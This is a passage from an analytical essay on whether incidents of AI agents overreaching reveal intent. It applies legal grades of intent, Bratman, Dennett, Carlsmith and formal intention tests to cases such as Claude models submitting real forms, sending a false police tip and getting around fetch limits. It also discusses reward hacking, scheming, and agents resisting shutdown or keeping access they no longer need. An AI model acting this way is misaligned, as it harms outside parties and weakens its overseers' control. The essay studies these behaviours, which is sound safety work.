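# Whether incidents of AI agents pursuing narrow goals reveal intent

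## What intent could mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to complete a task over many steps. Agents sometimes cause harm along the way by filing forms they should not file, using access that nobody gave them, or breaking into other organisations' computers. Knowing whether an agent intended the harm helps its developer decide what to fix, and helps predict what a more capable agent might do in the same position.

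In a test, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unreleased model a practice copy of a government form to fill in, and the model submitted the real form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that either the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category for cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have", which describes the act but not the reason for it. The model may have mistaken the live page for a practice one. It may have registered the difference but submitted the form because the task seemed to call for it, or even though it had also registered that nobody wanted a real filing. It may also have wanted the filing for some further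 end, though no one has suggested this. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to persistence, meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot finish the task as given. Persistence is compatible with nearly all of these explanations.

### Tasks, scorers and reward hacking

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who run them, describes an agent as a language model combined with an execution loop and tools. The loop is an ordinary program that gives the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model picks, returns the result, and repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or time runs out.

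Operators often give an AI agent an open task, which states the result they want and lets the agent decide how to get it, such as "get this analysis to run". In tests and in training, a scorer, which is a program or another model, then passes or fails the attempt. Scorers commonly apply a narrow objective, a measure of success that counts one result and ignores other things people care about. For example, a scorer might check whether the analysis produced the right number but not whose computer the agent used to produce it.

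Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. A standard example is a coding agent that makes a failing test pass by editing the test. The term covers any such result, whatever caused it, even though the word "hacking" suggests a motive. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and the training procedure makes the steps that led to high marks more likely. An agent may therefore come to exploit a flaw in the scorer because the same steps led to high marks before, without any internal representation of the scorer. It may also get the same score by working out what the scorer checks and aiming at that.

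The vocabulary can also mislead because "intent" sometimes refers to the operator rather than the agent. Chocron and colleagues classify harm as unintentional if the person who deployed the agent did not seek it, including when the agent overoptimises its goal or pursues intermediate goals that its operator never specified. Harm from a break-in that an agent planned with great care could therefore still count as "unintentional". This is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but it doesn't establish whether the agent intended the harm. News reports of "unintended" model behaviour are usually just as unclear about whose intent they mean.

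### Four questions inside one

"Did it intend this?" runs together at least four questions about the agent itself, and the answers can come apart.

Intent could mean that the agent knew what it was doing. In the case of the practice form, this would mean the model had recognised that the page was live. If it had not, it misperceived the page, and better labelling of test pages might fix the problem.

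If the agent did know, did it also know that the act was not allowed? Instructions often don't cover the act in question. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model sent a false tip about a homicide through a police web form. Search Engine Journal reports that its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Most people would think the prohibition too obvious to write down, but whether the model understood it is a question of fact about the model. From here on, "overreach" means an agent knowingly acting beyond the scope it was given.

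The harm an agent causes may be its aim or a by-product. An agent that uses a stranger's server to finish a calculation has no evident interest in inconveniencing the stranger, but its use of the server is not a by-product, because that is how it finishes the calculation. Task-level intent means acting in order to pass the present task, including by means the agent knows are not allowed.

The last question is whether the act served a goal beyond the task, meaning one that would keep guiding the agent after the task ends or in unrelated tasks. The form of this that most worries safety researchers is scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of developers or users. How bad the behaviour looks is an unreliable guide to whether an agent has such a goal. A scheming agent might not fit the everyday picture of bad intent, because it could break no rules for a long time and behave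 well in order to keep its position. An agent with no aim beyond its task might still do something quite destructive to pass it.

### The law's grades

Criminal law distinguishes mental states more finely than ordinary speech does, because it has to sort them for practical purposes. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US state legislatures, divides them into four grades. These grades are useful here as a vocabulary, and using them doesn't imply that an agent could be guilty of a crime. For example, an agent that shares a computer with a human colleague might, while doing its task, delete a folder holding the only copy of the colleague's results.

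| Grade | What the Code requires as to a result | The agent and the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Bringing about the result is the actor's conscious object | The agent deletes the results because the scorer would rank them above its own |
| Knowledge | The actor is practically certain that the result will follow | The agent needs disk space, has read that there is no other copy, and deletes the folder |
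| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent notes that the folder may be someone's only copy and deletes it without checking |
| Negligence | The actor should have been aware of such a risk and was not | The agent deletes every large folder and never considers whose they are |

Negligence, unlike the other levels, doesn't require a particular thought. It compares conduct with a standard of care, so one can apply it to a system without assuming that the system has thoughts. The difficulty is in setting the standard, since the Code's "reasonable person" has no agreed counterpart among machines. One of Anthropic's cases seems to belong at this level. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. If that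 explanation is right, the model was trying to comply but misunderstood how the website worked.

The Code also applies its grades separately to each element of an offence: the conduct, the circumstances and the result. An agent could purposely press "submit" (the conduct) but be only negligent in failing to recognise that the form was real (a circumstance). Much of the disagreement over whether an agent "deliberately" did something goes away once people say which element they mean.

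The grades largely leave out two of the four questions, which are whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule and whether it had a goal beyond the task. Criminal law generally does not require the accused to know that the act was illegal, and it mostly leaves ulterior motive to sentencing. Both questions therefore need separate evidence. The law of attempt is a partial exception, because when a crime is incomplete, guilt depends much more on the actor's purpose.

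The distinction between purpose and knowledge follows an older one between what an agent intends and what it only foresees. The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham called intended consequences directly intentional and merely foreseen ones obliquely intentional. Intended consequences include both the agent's ends and its means. A side effect is neither, and if the agent expected it, it is foreseen but not intended. The agent that needed disk space foresaw the colleague's loss but did not intend it, because a backup would not have interfered with its goal.

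### What intentions do

That remark about the backup suggests a way to detect intentions, and the philosopher Michael Bratman supplied the theory behind it. Many philosophers had held that to intend something is just to have a suitable combination of desires and beliefs. Bratman (1984) argued in *Two Faces of Intention* that this leaves out planning. People decide in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive, and the resulting plans coordinate their later conduct in a way that desires do not. Bratman considered an intention a distinct state of mind, typically one element of such a plan, that can be recognised by its role in coordinating conduct.

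Part of an intention's role is to persist. Bratman's later paper *Planning and the Stability of Intention* describes intentions as rationally resistant to reconsideration. A planner with limited time cannot reconsider every decision at every step, and often leaves decisions alone out of habit, without deliberating. Too much resistance is also a fault, and Makowski's *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (2016) adds plasticity as a further norm that planners should meet. Intentions also shape further planning, because someone who has settled on an end has to work out the means. Finally, intentions rule out conflicting options. A person who knows there is time for only one can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but cannot rationally intend both, because it must be possible to carry out a plan if the planner's beliefs are true.

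In an AI agent, each of these roles has observable effects. Suppose two agents each delete a log file, one to free disk space and the other to remove the record of what it did. Both then learn that a second copy exists elsewhere. This is irrelevant to the agent that needed space. The agent that wanted the record gone now has a problem to solve, will probably look for a way to reach the copy, and should reject any plan that would create a third. The same reasoning applies to constraints. If an agent had adopted "do not submit" as an intention, it should have rejected every plan that involved submitting. Accepting such a plan suggests either that the constraint never had that role or that the agent did not see that the plan led to a submission. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned Bratman's roles into a formal specification for artificial agents.

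Persistence alone is weak evidence of intent, because a system trained on tasks that reward retrying will retry whether or not it has anything we would call a plan. An agent is less likely to look for new ways to reach a goal, or to reject options that conflict with it, purely by rote.

Another argument in Bratman's 1984 paper matters for incidents. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, but each target is hard to hit, so it makes sense to try for both. Suppose the player hits the first target through skill, in just the way attempted. The player surely hit it intentionally. If that required intending to hit it, the player must also have intended to hit the second target, since the two cases are symmetrical. But those intentions can't both fit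 into a plan the player believes possible, so having both would be irrational, and the player has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that doing something intentionally requires intending something, but not necessarily that thing.

An agent that tries one route after another until one works may get into a system intentionally without ever having planned to get into that system. Bratman saw a benefit in separating acting intentionally from having a plan, because concern with responsibility can then shape which actions people call intentional without distorting the account of what was going on in the actor's mind. The distinction is useful in incident reports on agents for the same reason, since they also have to address both responsibility and what was going on inside the agent.

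### Predicting behaviour and causing it

All of this borrows the language of minds. There are two ways to use that language without first deciding whether machines have them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), treated talk of beliefs and desires as a way to predict behaviour. We work out what a thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Where this works reliably, and better than reasoning from the thing's physics or design, Dennett held that the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and that having them involves nothing more. On this approach, "the agent intended to file the form" is a prediction about what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. It would have looked for another way in if the live site had also been down, and it would not have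 stopped at a page marked "official use only". The approach relies only on behaviour, and a single incident supplies very little of it. The agent would have pressed the same button whether it wanted to submit the form, wanted a pass from the scorer, or was confused about which page it was on.

The alternative is to treat an intention as a state inside the system that represents an outcome and helps to cause the action. Bratman's theory takes this view. This is a claim about mechanism, so removing or altering the state should change the behaviour. Evidence for such a state is harder to get, and an agent's own account of why it acted is a poor substitute. Anthropic cautions that a model's explanations of its actions are not enough to establish its motives reliably, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

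In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on whether AI systems might scheme, draws a distinction that complicates both approaches. He notes that most discussion of AI risk assumes one can predict advanced systems by treating them as though they pursued goals. This way of talking suggests a system in which one part holds the goal and a separate part works out how to achieve it. Carlsmith calls a system that really has this structure cleanly goal-directed. In a messy system, the appearance of a goal emerges from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and there may be no clear line between the system's ends, means, beliefs and abilities. The difference is one of degree, and Carlsmith puts humans somewhere in the middle, since a person can reason flexibly about an unfamiliar task but can also reach into a cookie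 jar without thinking.

Messiness makes prediction harder because the inference from "it acted as if it wanted X" to "it will pursue X elsewhere" depends on the goal holding steady when circumstances change. Brittle heuristics stop promoting the apparent goal once the inputs shift a little. A model that moved on from a broken practice form to a live one might give up if the page were worded differently. Messiness also makes it harder to search for an internal state, since there may be no single state to find. Carlsmith imagines an animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for charity and does it worse than an equally able but indifferent colleague, because compassion is mixed into how he perceives and handles the animals. If values and skills are mixed like this in a neural network, a researcher looking for the intention behind an act may find only a broad disposition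 without clear boundaries.

None of this is reassuring in itself because, as Carlsmith points out, humans are messy and still seek power. He also does not claim that the usual assumptions about goals are right. He names confusion about goal-directedness as one of his top candidates for how thinking about AI alignment might be substantially misguided.

Messiness matters more for some of the four questions than for others. Even if a model is a tangle of heuristics, there can be an answer to whether it had registered that the page was live, or that it had been told to stop, because each of these concerns one step in one task. Having a goal beyond the task requires more. On Carlsmith's account, a model is a schemer only if its good behaviour depends on a calculation that behaving well will bring it, or other AIs, power, and it is ready to drop that behaviour when the time comes. He tentatively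 suspects that scheming takes a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than ordinary helpful work does. A trained habit of trying the next route when one is blocked could take an agent past a broken form, and perhaps past an explicit prohibition, without any such calculation.

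## How a narrow objective causes side effects, and when an outcome counts as intended

When training rewards a score that leaves out something people care about, an agent that gets better at raising the score will often use that thing up. It can do this without wishing to harm anyone, so a side effect alone is poor evidence of what the agent wanted.

### What the score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this claim. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The person has to act through a robot whose objective, the proxy, includes only some of the attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy for as long as it can.

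The running example in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is a recommender system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because community well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. The proxy reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Compared with the even split, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

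The proof of their first theorem is short. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy. So if the robot ever settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum.

That need not be a disaster, because the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it is disastrous. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach that level must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any given bad outcome, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leads to one at least as bad. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this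 guarantee. With some technical assumptions, the condition holds when each additional unit of an attribute brings less benefit relative to the resources it takes.

Neither proof depends on what the robot believes, or on what it wants apart from a higher proxy score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box, and their result covers every method of optimisation. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the wider literature on reward hacking, that the gap between the score and true quality is a property of the proxy and not of the optimiser's intent.

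It is less clear how much of this applies to AI agents. The theorems assume a proxy that always rewards more of what it measures and a robot that never stops. Many scorers only pass or fail an attempt, so an agent that has passed gains nothing by sacrificing anything further. Things the score omits are also at risk only if preserving them makes it harder to score well, as when a colleague's folder takes up disk space the agent needs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that an incomplete score doesn't prove reward hacking must occur, because hacking also requires an optimiser able to exploit the missing or wrongly valued information.

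The strength of the optimiser therefore matters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses methods that steer a language model's outputs towards a higher proxy score without retraining it. Under fairly general conditions, true quality either always moves in the same direction as steering increases, or has exactly one turning point, after which further gains in the proxy score make it worse. To explain why training has a similar effect, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) hypothesises that when quite different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, receive the same score, training pushes the model towards whichever takes less work.

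None of these results shows how much damage to expect. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, it scores the worse one higher. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't determine whether the agent's final policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

Outside training there may be no numerical score, but an open task works in much the same way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's prompt as the proxy. The prompt conveys only part of what the user has in mind, which includes options they have already rejected. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes how some agents operating a computer for a user treated intrusive, system-wide changes as authorised, even where safer options existed, when the wording of an instruction implied that success or convenience mattered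 more than leaving the system alone. If they did read the instruction that way, they made a mistake about permission rather than overreaching.

Checks also often omit cost. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 48 incidents in which coding agents caused direct financial loss, mostly by setting up more computing resources than the job needed. The agents' work passed the syntax checks, which don't measure cost.

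Some side effects don't fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, in which a robot gives things up because it gets something in return. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that in tests on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake and could not undo the deletion. An agent that deletes the wrong machine may gain nothing from it, and a better-designed objective would not necessarily have prevented the mistake.

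### Charging the agent for what it changes

A designer who can't list everything that matters can still charge the agent for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed two ways of doing this, and one formula covers both:

total reward = r − β × average over x of f( Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(actual) )

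Here r is the reward for the task and β sets how heavily side effects count. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at its last step. For Krakovna and colleagues, x ranges over possible states of the world, Vₓ is how easily the agent could still reach state x, and f counts only decreases in Vₓ. An action therefore gets a large penalty if it puts many states out of reach. For Turner and colleagues, x ranges over other goals the agent might have had, Vₓ is how well it could still achieve goal x, and f counts both increases and decreases in Vₓ.

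Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more able to do things, as well as for becoming less able, because an agent that hides from the people who would switch it off keeps more of its options than one that lets them correct it. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the role of β with two examples. An agent crossing a room could save a little time by breaking a vase in its path, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both acts are irreversible, but with a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward for saving time, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

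A penalty for side effects can give an agent bad incentives, depending on the baseline used to measure them. If the agent is penalized for any difference from the world's starting state, it has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, such an agent takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent hadn't acted. Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing at the last step removes both incentives, but the agent then has to look ahead to detect delayed effects.

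Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals were enough for their agent to avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. But the agent never reached its own goal when the penalty was heavy enough, and the version that learned without a model of its environment failed a test involving an off-switch. The experiments took place in small simulated grids, where a program can list every state, whereas an agent on a company's network has no such list. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem.

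Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered a stricter rule in their model, under which the robot holds every omitted attribute exactly where it was. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but they concede that this is hard to arrange when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. They also show that people can keep the robot useful by revising its proxy as conditions change, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react.

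A penalty for harm makes causing it less worthwhile, but an agent will still cause harm if the reward is large enough. This matters for intent because an agent that causes harm despite a penalty can act exactly like one that never faced a penalty.

### Three agents that act alike

Suppose an agent has two ways to pass a task. The allowed route passes with probability 0.10. A forbidden workaround passes with probability 0.90 but does harm of size 1.0 to someone outside the task, and the score ignores that harm. If the agent gives the harm a weight of w, the workaround is worth 0.90 − w to it and the allowed route is worth 0.10, so it takes the workaround whenever w is below 0.80.

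Agents that weigh the harm very differently can meet that condition. An indifferent agent gives it no weight (w = 0). A half-caring agent (w = 0.5) would give up fifty percentage points of its chance of passing to spare the victim. A harm-seeking agent (w = −0.1) treats the harm as a small bonus. All three take the workaround, so a log of their actions would look the same, and they behave differently only when the allowed route improves.

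| Agent | Value of the workaround | Allowed route at 0.10 | Allowed route at 0.60 | Allowed route at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-caring (w = 0.5) | 0.40 | Workaround | Allowed route | Allowed route |
| Indifferent (w = 0) | 0.90 | Workaround | Workaround | Allowed route |
| Harm-seeking (w = −0.1) | 1.00 | Workaround | Workaround | Workaround |

When the allowed route's pass rate is 0.95, only the harm-seeking agent still takes the workaround. At 0.60, the half-caring agent has switched to the allowed route but the indifferent agent hasn't. In general, an agent switches once that pass rate exceeds 0.90 − w, so its switching point shows how much it minds the harm. Researchers can vary the pass rate in an experiment, but an incident shows behaviour at only one rate, or one column of the table. That column is often the least informative, because agents have most reason to look for workarounds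 when the allowed route is failing, especially when the task is impossible.

The comparison can miss a weak preference for harm. A harm-seeking agent with w = −0.03 values the workaround at 0.93, so it would still take the allowed route at 0.95. A bigger problem is that the comparison can't distinguish a lack of concern from a mistaken belief about the harm. An agent that cares fully about the harm (w = 1) but thinks there is only an even chance of anyone being hurt values the workaround at 0.40, as the half-caring agent does, and behaves exactly like that agent in every column. Changing the odds of the two routes can't separate these explanations, though making the harm unmistakable to the agent might.

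Leaving harm out of the score gives the agent no reason to avoid or seek it, so a negative w would have to come from something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way a score could give an agent a goal that nobody intended. The designer gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate step that is useful only on the way to the real goal. In the paper's example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent elsewhere for a very long time, so an agent maximising its average reward stays at the intermediate step. By analogy, an agent rewarded in training for gaining access, as a sign of progress, might come to seek access when no task required it. The paper's result is a mathematical one about a toy problem, and it doesn't show that any existing agent has such a goal.

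### A test for intention

The workaround example took each agent's wants as given. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to derive an agent's intentions from its wants. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

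In their first case, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. To apply the definition, we need an alternative action, and the obvious one is leaving the garage alone. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the trouble and risk of the fire subtract 4, and he doesn't care about the car. (Ward and colleagues give no figures.) Burning the garage is then worth 6 and leaving it alone is worth 0.

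If Bob were certain to get the payout without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 to him, more than the 6 he gets from setting the fire. He would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were certain to destroy the car, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, because Bob wouldn't have his payout. He would still want the fire, so the destruction of the car was a side effect that he foresaw but did not intend.

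This corresponds to Bentham's direct intention. Bob would also meet the Model Penal Code's standard of knowledge for the car, since he was practically certain of the result.

Ward and colleagues then refine the definition, because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Someone might give to charity to help others, to look good and to get a tax deduction, but keep the money if only one of these were on offer. Under the refined definition, an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together would make the alternative just as good. Every outcome in the set must be needed, which excludes incidental ones such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

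Under that last requirement, an outcome the agent welcomes counts as intended only if the agent needed it to find the act worthwhile. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 3 to him, so that burning the garage is now worth 9. A guaranteed payout without a fire is worth 10, so if he were offered one, he still wouldn't light the fire. The loss of the car therefore doesn't count as intended, even though it pleases him. If the loss were worth 5 to him, burning the garage would be worth 11, and the guaranteed payout would no longer be enough to stop him. The loss of the car would then be part of his reason for lighting the fire.

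An agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome that happens by luck, even if the agent wanted it. For example, a spy might send signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that, because it would have happened anyway. Intent also depends on what the agent believes. If a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle, he did not intend that death.

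Under the definition, only the harm-seeking agent in the workaround example intended the harm. Suppose the allowed route were guaranteed to pass as often as the workaround. It would then be worth 0.90 to an agent that took it and did no harm. The workaround is worth 0.90 to the indifferent agent and 0.40 to the half-caring one, so the allowed route would be at least as good for both, which means they intended only to pass. The workaround is worth 1.00 to the harm-seeking agent, and the allowed route matches that only if the harm is guaranteed as well.

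We can apply the same steps to an agent that uses a stranger's server to finish a calculation and slows down the stranger's website as a result. If the calculation were certain to finish anyway, the agent would have no use for the server, so it intended to finish the calculation. If it had enough computing power of its own, it would also leave the server alone, so it intended to get the computing power as a means. If the website were going to be slow that day regardless, the agent would still use the server, so the slowdown was a side effect.

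Under this definition, an agent intends the means to its goal, and some of those means look alarming. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that must acquire beans, operate the machine and resist any attempt to switch it off in order to fetch coffee. The robot intends all of these steps, including the resistance, even though its only goal is the coffee. Likewise, an agent that evades its overseers during a task may do so intentionally without having a goal beyond the task.

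### Reading intentions from behaviour

Because an agent's values can't be observed directly, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. An observer fixes an outcome so that it will happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If so, the agent intended that outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the original when the agent makes the best possible choice under every such change and alters its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so.

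If the allowed route passes only as often as the workaround, the indifferent agent has no reason to switch and might keep using the workaround. An observer could then wrongly conclude that the agent was never trying to pass. Making the allowed route slightly more likely to pass than the workaround, as in the 0.95 column, avoids this.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what it did, although in training it had behaved exactly like an agent seeking coins. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its route, so by the same test it intended to get them.

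Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user says they may be having a heart attack and asks about taking aspirin, and the model's reply is to call for help. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, the reply is to take the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical attention.

Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text that gave instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, the model refused. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so a naive reading is that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive. Or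 it may have known all along, and the new wording led it to prioritise being harmless over being helpful. The added sentence was meant only to guarantee the outcome, but it also gave the model information.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone investigating an incident, because almost every intervention on a language model changes the text it reads. Ward and colleagues say explicitly that the observer's causal model has to match the agent's own. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a more basic problem. A video-game agent chooses from a fixed list of moves, whereas a language model's actions are implicit in the text it produces. An investigator therefore has to decide which differences in wording count as a different action before saying that an agent "did something else". Pona and colleagues propose comparing actions by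 their high-level features, but someone still has to choose those features.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures intention differently, using two numbers. Agency is how much the agent could affect the chance of an event, and the intention quotient is how close the agent came to making that event as likely as it could. If the record of what happened provides too little evidence, the method generates counterfactual scenarios to add more, and its result can be that there isn't enough evidence. Incident reports would be better if they allowed for that result too. But in the workaround example, every agent that takes the workaround makes the harm as likely as it can, so the indifferent agent would have the same intention quotient for the harm as the harm-seeking one. The measure is more useful when an agent could have done its task equally well without causing the harm.

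### Whose model, and which target?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the whole idea of measuring goal-directedness. They mainly criticise a measure that counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour. They consider a mouse in a maze. If the mouse heads steadily for the cheese, the measure is high. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a cheese-seeking strategy as any. If a black hole replaces the cheese and every path leads into it, a mouse "collecting" black holes looks just like a lost one, and whether we call it goal-directed depends on how we set up the model.

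They also ask how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and all three descriptions usually predict the same path. They conclude that goal-directedness expresses only how well a formal model fits a system and isn't an objective measure. They add that the calculations become intractable when agents respond to each other's choices, which makes the measure hard to apply to incidents involving many agents.

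The point about granularity also applies to incidents. An agent that breaks into a server to pass a task might be trying to find the correct answer, get the scorer's approval, or just get past an obstacle. Each of these goals predicts the break-in. An investigator whose model has only a single variable, "passes the task", can't distinguish them and will report an intention to pass because the model includes no alternative.

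The observer's choices determine which question gets asked more than they determine the answer, so they don't make intentions a matter of taste. For example, investigators could test whether the agent would have left the server alone if it already had the correct answer but no pass mark. Two investigators who run this comparison should get the same result, because the result depends on the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument does undermine any report that an agent "was goal-directed" or "intended harm" if the report omits which outcomes the investigators considered and what they compared.

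Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, criticizes a different shortcut, inferring misalignment from bad results. A system that does what its developers want can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Human intentions are also easy to reconstruct afterwards, so unless somebody fixed the target in advance, people can call almost any harmful consequence "unintended". Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an act by what the person could have known at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did great damage, a standard based on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect, although nothing about it had changed.

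The argument is about misalignment, but it applies at least as strongly to intent, which is a narrower claim about why the agent acted. It also gives investigators a reason to get an agent's scope in writing before the next incident. They can then check whether the agent exceeded a scope such as "use only these machines" without guessing what the operator would have said.

### How much one incident should change anyone's mind

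Outcomes are still some evidence of intent. A fact about an incident favours one explanation over another to the extent that it was more likely under that explanation. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds before learning the fact by this ratio gives the odds after learning it.

Imagine 1,000 incidents in which an agent submitted a real form it should not have. All the numbers here are invented. In 330 incidents the agent misread the situation, in 660 it knowingly did what was needed to pass, and in 10, or 1%, it was pursuing a goal beyond the task. Investigators then learn one fact about one of these incidents.

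| Explanation | All incidents | Agent knew the page was live | Agent kept access it had no further use for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the situation | 330 | 0 | 7 |
| Task-level intent | 660 | 396 | 13 |
| Goal beyond the task | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Share with a goal beyond the task | 1% | 1.5% | 20% |

Suppose first that the records show the agent knew the page was live. Records show this in only 60% of the cases where the agent did know. Finding it rules out misreading, and nearly all of that probability shifts to task-level intent. The finding is only 1.5 times as likely if the agent had a goal beyond the task (60%) as if it didn't (40%), so the probability of such a goal rises from 1% to about 1.5%. Someone reading that the agent "knew exactly what it was doing" might well think it had risen much more.

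Suppose instead that the agent passed but kept access to a system it no longer needed for the task. The table uses assumed rates of 50% for agents with a goal beyond the task and 2% for the rest, which might forget to clean up. The ratio is 25, which raises the probability that the agent has such a goal from 1% to about 20%. That is a good reason to investigate, though an ordinary explanation is still four times as likely.

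A fact's weight as evidence for an explanation depends on how rarely the rival explanations would produce it, not on how shocking it is. The workaround example is the limiting case because, with the allowed route at 0.10, the half-caring, indifferent and harm-seeking agents are all certain to take the workaround. Every likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, and seeing the workaround can't help anyone choose between them, however serious the harm.

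Facts from a single incident are rarely independent, so an investigator can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. Ten independent facts with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to about 58 and raise the probability from 1% to about 37%. But an agent that tried many routes, ignored several warnings and worked for hours may have done all of it because of one trained habit of persisting. Once the investigator knows about that habit, the later facts add little.

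The starting figure also matters. With a ratio of 25, someone who began at 0.1% would reach about 2.4%, and someone who began at 10% would reach about 74%. These two people could agree on what happened in an incident and how to weigh it, and still disagree about what the agent was probably doing.

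## What the developers' and institutes' incident reports show

Most of what the public knows about incidents like these comes from the companies whose models caused them. Anthropic published a set of mild incidents in four categories on 9 October 2026. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a token or a fee to reach data, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gives less detail about each case than it otherwise would.

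### What the models knew in the milder cases

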